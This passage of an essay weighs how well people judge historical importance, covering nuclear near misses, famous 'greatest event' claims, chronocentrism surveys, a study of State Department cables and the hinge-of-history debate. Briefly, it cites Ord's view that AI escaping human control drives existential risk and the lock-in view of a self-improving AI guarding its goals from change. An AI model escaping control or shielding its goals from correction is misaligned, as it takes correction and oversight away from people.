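Near misses provide information that a count of years without nuclear war leaves out. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviets going to war had seemed "somewhere between one out of three and even". If the probability of nuclear war was one in three, the average risk over 80 years would be about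 0.5% a year, even if every other year had been perfectly safe. If it was one in a hundred, the crisis would add only about 0.01% to the yearly average. Kennedy's estimate was not only for nuclear war, but he also made it without knowing about the torpedo.

False alarms are even harder to interpret. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong. His judgment alone may have prevented a nuclear war. But his superiors might also have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack, and the radars would have shown nothing. Frequent near misses are more likely if the yearly risk of nuclear war is high, so they should raise estimates of that risk somewhat above what the absence of nuclear war alone suggests. The size of the increase depends on how many more safeguards would have had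 to fail each time, and people who study the same incident disagree about that.

The same arithmetic shows why the debate's importance is so uncertain. Suppose that the treaties and the norm against use reduced the yearly risk from 1.1% to 1%, and that argument caused all of the reduction. The probability of getting through 80 years would rise from about 41% to 45%, a gain of 3.5 percentage points in the chance of avoiding what could be hundreds of millions of deaths. That could put the debate above most others in history, even though the critics lost every early decision. But the record of peace is almost equally probable with either risk, so it cannot show whether the reduction happened. The case for a high ranking has to rest on the history of particular decisions, where there is some evidence that argument had an influence, though not much.

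### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

Nuclear weapons are a common precedent for AI, but *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that much of the work on AI and war relies too heavily on the comparison. It treats nuclear weapons as a relatively narrow technology and AI as a general-purpose one, closer to electricity. Electricity changed armed forces slowly, through radio, searchlights, submarine engines and more productive factories, and it most helped countries that already had a strong electrical industry. If AI develops similarly, there may be no single AI weapon for governments to argue about, and no single decision like Truman's. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) accepts the comparison for catastrophic risks but points out that AI models can spread cheaply, whereas a bomb requires rare materials and large plants.

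Several of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list suggest that the bomb was easier to control than AI. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, while private companies develop most AI. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect, and Fermi and Rabi relied on this when they proposed a pledge without inspections. The General Advisory Committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had no known civilian use, so giving it up would have cost the economy nothing, whereas giving up AI would have an economic cost.

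In other respects, agreement was harder to reach in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers then knew less about each other, and had less in common, than today's do. But they also note that once a nuclear arsenal can survive an attack and retaliate, enlarging it adds little to a country's security, and they see no comparable plateau for AI. If deterrence kept the peace after the arguments for control had failed, it depended on that plateau, which countries competing over AI may not have.

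## The Moon landing and other events called the greatest in history at the time

The scientists who warned about nuclear war were describing something that has not happened, but President Richard Nixon made an equally sweeping claim about an event that had just finished, the first Moon landing. Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins returned to Earth on the morning of 24 July 1969, and Nixon greeted them aboard the aircraft carrier USS Hornet in the Pacific. He spoke to them through the window of a sealed trailer, where they were staying in case they had brought back germs from the Moon.

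The conversation was light at first. They talked about baseball, according to the Nixon Foundation, and Frank Borman, who had flown round the Moon the year before, teased Collins for saying "fantastic" four times in four minutes. In the foundation's transcript, Nixon closed by saying this was "the greatest week in the history of the world since the Creation" because it had made the world infinitely bigger and brought its peoples closer together than ever before.

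Others made more cautious claims. Robison (1969), in *Footprints on the Moon*, told the House of Representatives that the landing was "one of the most fantastic technical and scientific accomplishments" of mankind's history, a description that could also fit many other accomplishments. A news script from the day of the splashdown, held in the Marist College archives, called the landing a major milestone and "perhaps even a turning point", and added that Nixon was convinced it was all that and more.

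Others quickly objected. Nixon recalled in his memoirs that his friend, the evangelist Billy Graham, told him he might have been "a little excessive". Graham was thinking of the birth, death and resurrection of Christ. Pablo Picasso told The New York Times that the landing meant nothing to him. The day before the launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy had brought poor families and mule-drawn wagons to the launch site to protest government spending on space while Americans went hungry.

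The landing still ranks high in some lists. In a 1999 poll by the Newseum, a museum of journalism, American journalists and scholars placed it second among the news stories of the century, after the bombing of Hiroshima. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. thought that people in 500 years would remember the twentieth century mainly for the start of space exploration. But the landing has done little to change how people live, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. It may have been unusually contingent, since the Soviet Union gave up its own attempt in the 1970s and neither country had much reason to go once the race was over, but that matters little if the landing's significance is small.

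Nixon's stated reason looks wrong. The Vietnam War went on for almost six more years, and it is hard to find any quarrel between nations that the landing settled. His ranking could still prove right if people eventually live on other worlds and date that history from 1969, though they could equally date it from 1961, when Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space.

### A cable, a network and a map

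In August 1858 a company founded by the American businessman Cyrus Field finished laying the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The Times of London declared that nothing since Columbus's discovery of America was at all comparable. On 16 August Queen Victoria and President James Buchanan exchanged greetings over the cable, and Buchanan hoped it would be a bond of perpetual peace between their countries. The Queen's 98 words took about sixteen hours to transmit. The cable failed within weeks, and engineers did not complete a lasting one until 1866.

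Many people expected the telegraph to end wars. One wrote that it was "promoting peace and harmony throughout the world" (quoted in The New Atlantis from Tom Standage's history *The Victorian Internet*). Goldman (2007), in a review of Standage's book, replies that the telegraph played an important role in imperialism and contributed to some of history's bloodiest wars. A short review can't establish how large that contribution was, but the general prediction of peace was wrong. Buchanan's narrower hope did better, because Britain and the United States have not fought each other since. They came closest to war in 1861, in a dispute over a British mail ship, and some historians think that slow messages helped prevent one by giving both governments time to calm down.

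The Times's claim about communication came true once a working cable cut the time for news to cross the ocean from about ten days to less than one. The economist Claudia Steinwender estimates that in the cotton trade, the resulting gain in efficiency was worth about 8% of the value of exports. That is a large benefit from one cable, but far smaller than the effects of Columbus's voyage in 1492.

John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the internet "the most transforming technological event since the capture of fire" in a discussion that Harper's Magazine printed in August 1995. He had previously ranked it with Gutenberg's printing press, but had decided that this comparison did not go back far enough. Fewer than 1% of people were online at the time, and about three quarters are now, so he was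 right that something very big was starting. He was much nearer the truth than the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that the internet would turn out to affect the economy no more than the fax machine had.

However, the developments Barlow compares the internet with include farming, writing and the steam engine. American productivity growth sped up for about ten years after 1995 and then slowed, and the long-run measures that bend sharply after 1800 show no second bend for the internet. His claim is too strong on present evidence, but the question remains open because the Industrial Revolution was also barely visible in the figures thirty years after the first steam-powered cotton mills.

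On 26 June 2000, when scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, President Bill Clinton called it "the most important, most wondrous map ever produced by humankind". That claim is easier to defend than calling it the greatest event in history, because it compares the draft only with other maps. He also predicted that it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. Ten years later, The New York Times reported that it had produced few new cures. Since then, the price of sequencing one person's genome has fallen from about $100 million to under $1,000. In 2023 regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that targets a gene whose role researchers had found by scanning many people's genomes. These advances suggest that Clinton's prediction was early, though a revolution covering most diseases is still a long way off.

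### Why famous examples give no base rate

These four cases are not a random sample, so they can't show that people who announce the greatest event in history are usually wrong. Writers repeat them because they are famous, and often because the speaker now looks a little foolish. Times Higher Education's *19th-century cyberspace*, another review of Standage's book, says there is "always something comforting" in finding that a supposedly new thing has happened before. Someone who wants that comfort can keep collecting failed claims, but however many they collect, these won't be evidence about the claims left out.

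Selection can also favor claims that turned out to be right. In September 1792 the poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe watched a French revolutionary army hold off the Prussians at Valmy. He later wrote that he told the soldiers around him that a new era in world history had begun that day. People still quote this as remarkable foresight. But Goethe published the account thirty years later, when the Revolution's consequences were known, and some historians doubt that he said it.

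Suppose people have made 1,000 such claims and ten were true. If later writers remember eight of the ten as foresight and twelve of the other 990 as blunders, 40% of the twenty remembered claims will be true, although the real rate is 1%. A writer who collects only the blunders will find a rate of zero. Neither collection is useful for judging the next claim.

More than one of these claims can be true, because most speakers mean that an event is the greatest so far, and a later event can surpass it. If 1,000 major events came in random order of importance, the first would certainly be the greatest so far, the second would be with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. These probabilities add up to about 7.5, so someone who called every event the greatest yet would be right seven or eight times in a thousand on average, and more often if events tend to grow in importance.

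A fair sample would have to start from claims collected before the outcome. For example, a researcher could search every speech by every American president and extract every sentence that ranks an event against all of history. The researcher would record what the speaker was comparing, set a date for the verdict, perhaps fifty years later, and choose judges who did not know who had made the claim. The date matters a great deal, because a judge in 1860 would have called the Atlantic cable a costly failure, while one in 1870 would have called it a success. The choice of judges matters too, since *Cross-Cultural Dimensions of Meaning in the Evaluation of Events in World History?*, which covers students in 30 countries and societies, found no universal agreement on what the major events meant.

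The sample also has to include events that nobody praised, because without them one can't calculate a likelihood ratio for such claims. Researchers have since tried something close to this with two million American diplomatic cables.

### Scoring a hundred forecasts

Nobody seems to have scored superlatives in this way, but there is a good example for technology forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. The wording and the deadline were both in print 33 years before the forecasts came due.

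*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, describes how Richard Albright scored those forecasts in 2002. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant a forecast that made the experts wonder what the forecasters were thinking. Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

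About 45% passed. The best included cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst were human hibernation, both long and short, mining by nuclear explosion, and cheap missile defence.

Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Another list in the book counts against a more generous reading that Muehlhauser considers, in which they meant only that each innovation had a good chance. It contains 25 further innovations that they described as substantially less likely, at even odds "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. If these were less likely, each of the first 100 must have had a probability above 83%, so at least 83 of them should have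 come true. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, more so than political pundits or untrained people who answer general knowledge questions.

He is careful about what else the score means, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations, and so there is no way to tell whether 45% was better than an informed person would have managed. Some entries, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges disagreed about them. A forecast that came true in 2010 still counts as a miss, which is harsh on a forecaster who was right about the direction, but without a deadline no forecast of this kind could be proved wrong.

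The 45% can't serve as a base rate for claims that an event is the greatest in history either. Kahn and Wiener predicted that certain things would exist, which is much easier than predicting that one of them will matter more than anything before it. If well-informed forecasters were right half as often as they expected on the easier question, a confident answer to the harder one deserves considerable suspicion.

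### The bias towards the present

In 1974 the sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word chronocentrism for "the belief that one's own times are paramount, that other periods pale in comparison". The best evidence of how common this belief is comes from surveys in which people choose the most important events in history.

James Liu, a psychologist in New Zealand, and his colleagues published such a survey in 2005, with university students from six Asian and six Western societies. Liu, Paez and colleagues repeated it with students in twelve more countries between 2003 and 2006 and published the results in *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009). They asked each student to imagine giving a seminar on world history and to write down, without a list to choose from, the seven events they would teach as the most important. The students also rated how positively they regarded each event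 and named the five people born in the last thousand years who had the most impact.

In the first survey, students in all twelve societies named the Second World War most often, and more than two thirds of the events and people came from the past 100 years. In the second, 72% of the events came from the twentieth century or the first few years of the twenty-first. The share ranged from 62% in Russia to 96% in East Timor, which became independent in 2002. War and politics made up three quarters of the answers.

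The second survey shows how the events discussed so far compare in students' minds. The table counts how many of the twelve national top-ten lists include each event.

| Event | Top-ten lists, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Second World War | 12 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 9 |
| Iraq War | 8 |
| Industrial Revolution | 6 |
| Atomic bomb | 6 |
| Moon landing | 3 |
| Abolition of slavery | 1 |
| Printing press | 0 |

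The Moon landing made the lists in China, Portugal and Hungary, where between 16% and 20% of students named it. The Iraq War had begun in 2003, at most three years before the students ranked it. In the earlier survey, the French and Industrial Revolutions each appeared on eight of the twelve lists, more than any other event except the world wars. Liu and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that the September 11 attacks and the Iraq War had displaced the two revolutions, at least temporarily. But the two surveys covered different countries, which may explain some of the change.

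School lessons can't be the main cause, because the newest events were too recent for textbooks. Liu and colleagues point to the news media, word of mouth, and nationalism. Most states are young, and students tend to name the events that founded their own. Every event in the Indian students' top ten dated from the twentieth century or later. News coverage alone was not enough, since the 2004 Asian tsunami received enormous coverage everywhere but made the lists only in India and Indonesia, two of the countries it struck.

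One could argue in the students' defense that recent events really are more important, because more people are alive to be affected and technology has made the effects larger. Rough arithmetic gives this some support. By the usual population estimates, about 30% of all the years people have lived since 1 CE came after 1900, so if importance depended only on how many people were alive, a student would pick about two of the seven events from that period. If it depended on production instead, a student would pick about six, because around 90% of production since 1 CE came after 1900, based on the income figures used earlier for the Industrial Revolution. The students picked five, so their preference for the recent past is not a mistake in itself, unless production is a poor guide to how much an event can change.

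The reply works less well for the events the students chose. Smallpox killed something like 300 million people in the twentieth century, and doctors had eradicated it by 1980. Its eradication was recent, depended on modern technology and affected every country, yet only the Spanish list has anything close to it, an entry for vaccinations. The size of the world's population can't explain why students in eight countries put the Iraq War in their top ten and left out the end of smallpox.

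## Two million diplomatic cables: a test of whether people can tell what will matter

The students who put the Iraq War in their top ten may have known too little about their own time, but knowing more would not have been enough if the philosopher Arthur Danto was right that an event's significance depends partly on what comes after it. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), he imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and instantly writes it all down. He argued that even this chronicler could not state the historical significance of the latest events.

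### What an ideal chronicler could not know

Danto's best-known example is the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". That year Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors out of a castle window, and their revolt grew into a war that lasted until 1648. A chronicler in 1618 could have recorded the fall in full detail but could not have known that a thirty years' war was beginning. Danto called such statements narrative sentences because they describe one event by referring to a later one, as does any claim that an event changed history.

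People who take part in events have the same difficulty. In *Knowledge and Narrative*, Van den Akker gives the example of Telemachus in the *Odyssey*, who hurries to the armoury for weapons and leaves the door open. He learns what he has done only after his enemies arm themselves.

Philosophers disagree about how much Danto proved. Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, points out that only the chronicle's latest entries lack a record of what happened afterward. By 1648 it would include both the fall from the window and the end of the war, so a reader could connect them. Danto's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for judging AI than for judging the printing press.

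Virmajoki (2025) objects in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler* that the thought experiment confuses the properties of events with relations between them. A woman becomes a grandmother when her grandchild is born. Nobody could have recorded this at her own birth, but that is hardly a deep fact about knowledge. If significance is a relation of this kind, Danto's conclusion is true but trivial.

*What did Danto show?* also accepts the conclusion but considers its practical importance negligible, since everyone already knows that an explanation has to wait if the outcome is undecided. It adds a second obstacle, that people may lack the concept they need. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley without noticing the marks glaciers had left all around him. The English people who did not notice the Industrial Revolution in the 1790s faced both obstacles, since most of the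 growth had not happened yet and nobody had coined the term.

Danto's argument rules out certainty about an event's significance, but guesses could still be useful. Weather forecasts are useful even though nobody can know for certain that it will rain tomorrow. We need data to find out how well people can guess.

### Turning the argument into a test

Risi, Sharma and Watts (2019) set out to measure this. They found Danto's argument compelling in theory, but noted that people called some events historic straight away, such as the Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, and still do. The ideal data would have been a complete list of events, including trivial ones, with each event's importance rated at the time and again decades later. Such a list would take decades to make, and historians don't agree on where one event ends and the next begins, so the researchers used documents to stand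 for events.

The test used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973, when the department began to store them electronically, and 1979, the last year for which it had released them. Cables were their main way of sending each other important information. Most concerned routine matters such as officials' travel plans, so the collection includes many events that nobody thought important.

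To identify which cables were later judged important, Risi and colleagues used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy. State Department historians compile it decades after the events, and the law requires it to be thorough, accurate and reliable. The historians had selected 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

The diplomats had never rated their cables for historical importance, so Risi and colleagues inferred a score from 22 kinds of marking. The label "Cherokee", which meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state, raised the score, as did secrecy and restricted handling. Labels for administrative business lowered it. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and decided how much each marking should count, and a program then calculated every cable's score.

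The researchers used a machine-learning model in place of Danto's chronicler. It consisted of many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a cable. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones. The model used the markings, other details such as the sender and subject labels, and the text, which the researchers had reduced to a mixture of 500 topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together. They trained it on the cables from 1973–78 and tested it on those from 1979.

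The model had an unfair advantage because it learned from the historians' selections for 1973–78, which they made decades later and nobody could have seen in 1979. But it was otherwise much weaker than Danto's chronicler, because it could not follow an argument or draw on anything outside the cables. Its performance is therefore not an upper limit on what a well-informed reader could have achieved.

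### Good evidence, and wrong 98 times in 100

Risi and colleagues first compared the selected cables with an equal number of unselected cables chosen at random. In this sample, the correlation between the diplomats' score and the probability of selection was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation fell as they added more unselected cables, reaching 0.45 in the full collection. There, the highest-scoring cables were only about four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-scoring ones.

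To count errors, the researchers chose a cut-off and treated every cable with a higher score as a prediction that historians would select it. A hit is a flagged cable that they did select, a false alarm is a flagged cable that they did not, and a miss is a selected cable that scored too low. Then:

Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

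Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians selected, and recall is the share of selected cables that the method flagged. F1 combines the two and stays close to the lower one. Flagging every cable would therefore give an F1 score near zero, because recall would be perfect but precision would be almost zero.

The 1979 test included 321,654 cables, of which historians had selected 168. The percentages and F1 scores below are calculated from the counts that Risi and colleagues report.

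| 1979 cables | Diplomats' markings | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

A cable picked at random had about a 0.05% chance of selection (the base rate). For a cable flagged by the diplomats' markings, the chance was about 2%, roughly 42 times as high. The markings flagged 10.1% of the selected cables and 0.23% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 43, which is more than ten times the ratio for the dark clouds in the earlier example.

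Still, 98% of the cables they flagged were false alarms, because there were about 1,900 unselected cables for every selected one. Even an error rate of 0.23% produces 753 false alarms across more than 321,000 cables. The model's likelihood ratio was about 300, and 86% of the cables it flagged were still false alarms. In both cases the researchers used the cut-off that gave the highest possible F1.

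The markings also missed nine in ten of the selected cables. One of those the model rated lowest was an unclassified administrative message about a State Department policy against hiring gay people. Historians now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. Nothing similar appears in the rest of the official record for 1973–79, so the model could not have learned that the subject would matter.

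Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", although they rightly reject the idea that nothing about historical significance can be predicted. But they overstate how strongly their low scores support Danto, because some of the errors have nothing to do with the future.

### When a false alarm may not be an error

Important negotiations produced dozens of cables, and historians needed only a few of them. Risi and colleagues therefore read all 200 cables the model had flagged and found that 83 of the 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as the hits. If those 83 count as correct, the model's precision rises from 13.5% to 55% and, by their calculation, its F1 rises to 0.24.

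The researchers did not report the same recount for the diplomats. If a similar share of the 753 false alarms concerned subjects that historians thought important, the diplomats' markings would have been right about half the time. That share could be lower, since many markings indicate secrecy rather than substance. But of the ten cables with the highest scores in the collection, eight concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The diplomats seem to have been much better at recognising a major subject than the 2% figure implies.

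The official record was also incomplete. The State Department did not publish its volume on the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979, until 2020, a year after the study. Some of the false alarms may therefore be cables that historians later selected or would have selected.

The study could also make the diplomats look better at judging importance than they were. The compilers wanted to document decisions at the highest level, so they had a reason to choose cables marked for the president or the secretary of state, even if the subjects of those cables turned out not to matter. The markings may have predicted who read a cable as much as how important its subject became.

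Diplomats marked a cable secret because a leak would do harm, and urgent because somebody had to act quickly, so the markings were not forecasts either. The 25 false alarms with the highest scores were nearly all secret, and the top two reported on highly sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Nobody had asked the diplomats who wrote them what people would think of these contacts in forty years. The study is therefore an indirect test of the politicians and journalists who call an event historic.

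Selection by these historians is also a narrow measure of importance, because it shows whether they found a document useful, not how much better or worse the events it described made the world. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, during the study period, and a historian of medicine would presumably have chosen different documents from those that best explain American foreign policy. Risi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be "many histories", in which people value the same events differently.

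### From a cable to a famous subject

A cable usually reports a single event, whereas a technology develops over decades, and people can revise their opinion of it as its effects appear. AI has also attracted more attention from governments, investors and the public than almost anything else of its time. It is more like the subjects of the ten highest-scoring cables than the subject of a typical cable among the 770. In the balanced sample, where trivial cables did not outnumber the others, the diplomats' markings had an F1 of 0.86. The study gives little reason to doubt that AI will have a prominent place in histories of the 2020s.

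Calling something the most important is a much stronger claim than calling it important. The historians selected 1,723 cables without ranking them, so the study does not test whether anyone could have identified the most important one. Its results still help show how much evidence such a claim needs. In the earlier example of a thousand equally likely candidates, evidence as strong as the diplomats' markings would raise the probability that the AI debate is the most important to about 4%, and evidence as strong as the model's score would raise it to about 23%.

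There is no good reason to think public statements about AI are as informative as the markings were. A diplomat who marked every cable urgent would have wasted senior officials' time and soon lost their trust, whereas a company head who wrongly calls the company's product historic faces few consequences. And if the thousand candidates are on the list because they were prominent, AI's prominence explains why it is on the list but is not further evidence that it comes first.

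The misses matter for any claim that compares AI with other current subjects. If historians' later interests are as hard to foresee now as they were in 1979, some of the most important disputes of the 2020s may be ones that few people are following. But a famous subject is still a better bet than any particular obscure one, because only about one in 2,100 of the cables that the diplomats' markings did not flag was later selected.

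### Testing the historians as well

The cable study takes the historians' verdict as correct. But historians also work from incomplete evidence, and any ranking of past debates depends on their judgment. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test that judgment. Its co-authors include Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of experts' forecasts. The article contains no new experiment, so it does not show how accurate historians are.

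Under the proposal, historians would write down what they expect missing evidence to show, and how confident they are, before it becomes available. Gill and colleagues call these predictions retrodictions. Britain's National Archives, for example, keep many government files closed for twenty years, so a historian can predict what a file contains and check the prediction when it opens. In a retrodiction tournament, organisers who had already seen newly released documents would ask many historians to predict what was in them.

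Gill and colleagues give an example of a claim that such a check would have caught. A historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, when Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt formed a close relationship. Later archival research found that the debts went on causing diplomatic tension for decades. Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, wrote that with the Soviet archives open, an enormous mass of earlier work on the Soviet Union would have to be "junked".

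Experts also have a poor record of predicting the future. In tournaments during the 1980s and 1990s, they made nearly 30,000 forecasts about world events. Those who explained everything by one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas did somewhat better. More recently, social scientists forecast how depression, prejudice and political polarisation would change in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they were no more accurate than ordinary Americans. Gill and colleagues think it would be a mistake to assume that historians would do better at predicting the contents of a file, even though the facts already exist and historians know the period.

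Retrodiction can test claims about what happened, but it can't directly test claims about what would have happened otherwise, a distinction Gill and colleagues also draw. For example, no archive holds a record of British politics without the petitions against slavery. However, facts about why officials acted can narrow the range of plausible counterfactuals. A historian who believes that public fear of fallout led to the 1963 test ban could predict how often that fear appears in records that are still closed. If it hardly appeared in them, the historian should lower their estimate of how much the protests influenced the ban.

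Penn State's *Predicting the Past* describes a pilot project designed to test up to 300 retrodictions about human rights, nuclear proliferation and sovereign debt. The same method would work for AI. Someone who thinks public warnings have changed a government's or company's decisions could write down what its internal papers will show, and how likely that is, before outsiders can read them.

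## The argument over whether the present is the most influential time in history

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that the present century is more influential than any other, past or future. Because the claim covers future centuries, nobody can check it against newly opened records, as historians can with some of their judgements. Philosophers disagree about whether it is true, and even more about how probable it is before considering the evidence.

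### From Parfit to Karnofsky

Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". As MacAskill points out, Parfit asserted this claim in his books without arguing for it. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, Parfit went further, saying that this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contained no other intelligent beings, in which case only humans could found a civilisation that spread across the galaxy and lasted billions of years. His one argument in the talk for the importance of this period was that a large asteroid or some other disaster could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and that the danger will fall once people have settled others.

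Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made a much fuller case in *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the period of danger from the first atomic test in July 1945, when people began to acquire the power to destroy themselves. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at about one in six. He attributes almost two thirds of that risk to AI that escapes human control. He puts the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. He expects this period to last a few centuries at most, since people will either control the risks or fail to survive them.

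Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, published a series of blog posts called *The Most Important Century* in 2021. He argued that AI systems able to do scientific research could speed up invention enough to make the world radically different within decades. He put the probability of such systems at more than 10% by 2036 and about two thirds by 2100. He also argued that the present looks strange on every plausible view of the future. Even if people take 100,000 years to spread across the galaxy, those alive today will have lived at the very beginning of that expansion.

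### A danger that passes and values that last

MacAskill finds two views behind such claims. One is the time of perils view, which takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have the wisdom to handle it, but that if they survive the next few centuries, they will learn to control the risks or spread out so widely that no single disaster can kill them all.

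This view requires the danger to be temporary. If the risk will be higher in some later century, that century may matter more, and if the risk stays high permanently, humanity probably has no long future to protect. People must also be able to reduce the risk, since a danger they can't affect gives them no influence.

On the value lock-in view, people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky are its best-known proponents. They expect that an AI system that can improve its own intelligence will get better at doing so, until it is more capable than all of humanity combined. Its goals will then determine what happens to every star system it can reach, and they will reflect human values only if people have given it the goals they intended. Those goals could last indefinitely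 because a machine could copy them exactly and protect them from change, whereas a human ruler dies and the next one may think differently.

The idea of a most influential time predates its application to AI. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined "one dominant age" whose people would use eugenics and scientific education to make their descendants whatever they pleased, and so become the masters of every later generation. He placed this age, as an example, in the hundredth century.

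MacAskill later wrote that history tends to go from early plasticity to later rigidity, like cooling glass. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, on the blog Crooked Timber, calls this contentious, along with his claims that society is plastic now and that people can shape the values of the far future. The historical evidence for permanent lock-in is thin. John Adams, the second US president, expected American institutions to last for thousands of years. They have so far lasted about 250, with a civil war and many amendments. Someone who thinks AI could make lock-in permanent can answer that Adams had no machine to enforce his wishes, but that argument depends on what such machines will be able to do, and history offers little evidence about that.

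Lock-in could also happen at another time. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), the forum post that began much of the recent dispute, suggests that a final world war, the constitution of a world government or the settlement of other solar systems might fix people's values for a very long time. Even someone certain that lock-in will happen needs a separate reason to expect it this century.

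### What MacAskill means by influential

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. He counts recruiting more altruists as investment. He chose this definition to help decide whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If civilisation may last for billions of years, a 200-year delay matters very little, so spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities are far better than later ones.

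In the 2019 version, the reader imagines choosing when in history to give an altruist an extra megajoule of energy, in the form of grain in the past, oil today or perhaps antimatter in the future. The most influential time is when the gift would do the most good.

Being the most influential time is different from being the most eventful. More may have happened in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but the world had about a fifth as many people in the seventeenth, so one person might have been able to change more. Influence also depends on knowledge. If a hunter-gatherer could have altered the whole human future but had no way to know it, MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential. But someone who knew in 1910 what Adolf Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have had great influence even if they never used it.

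Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if the opportunities stay the same. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right project, and a better-informed successor would have an 80% chance. If the project is worth the same in both cases, the successor would do a third more good with the money, on average, before counting any interest.

### A million centuries

MacAskill's main argument against the hypothesis is that its prior probability is tiny. He starts from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. By the same reasoning, a Scot who knows nothing else should put their chance of being the funniest person in Scotland at about one in five million.

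To apply this to centuries, MacAskill's 2019 post is based on time ending when natural star formation does, in about a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, the expected number of centuries is at least a million. MacAskill therefore suggested a prior of one in a million that this century is the most influential. He also considered spreading the probability over only the first tenth of civilisation's history, which gives one in 100,000.

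A prior of one in a million means odds of 1 to 999,999, and a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To get from the first to the second, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 999,999/9, or about 111,000. From a prior of 1%, with odds of 1 to 99, a likelihood ratio of 11 is enough.

| Prior for this century | Likelihood ratio that brings it to 10% | Probability if the likelihood ratio is 100 |
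|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 111,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 11 | 50% |
| 5% | 2 | 84% |

MacAskill doubts that the arguments for either view come close to a ratio of 10,000. A randomised trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 "decisive". The case for the hinge consists mostly of informal arguments about future events.

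He also tried to estimate the ratio directly. If people did live at the hinge, they would almost certainly see what looked like evidence for it. If they did not, they might still see such evidence in one of the last hundred centuries. That gives a ratio of 100. He thinks this is generous, since people could have found seemingly strong evidence at the birth of Christianity, in the Reformation, during early industrialisation and in the world wars. If ten of the hundred centuries looked like the hinge, the ratio is only 10.

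People in the past sometimes made such claims. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the neighbouring states, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king succeeded, but his dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years. Li Si was still partly right, because the idea of a unified China has lasted more than two thousand years.

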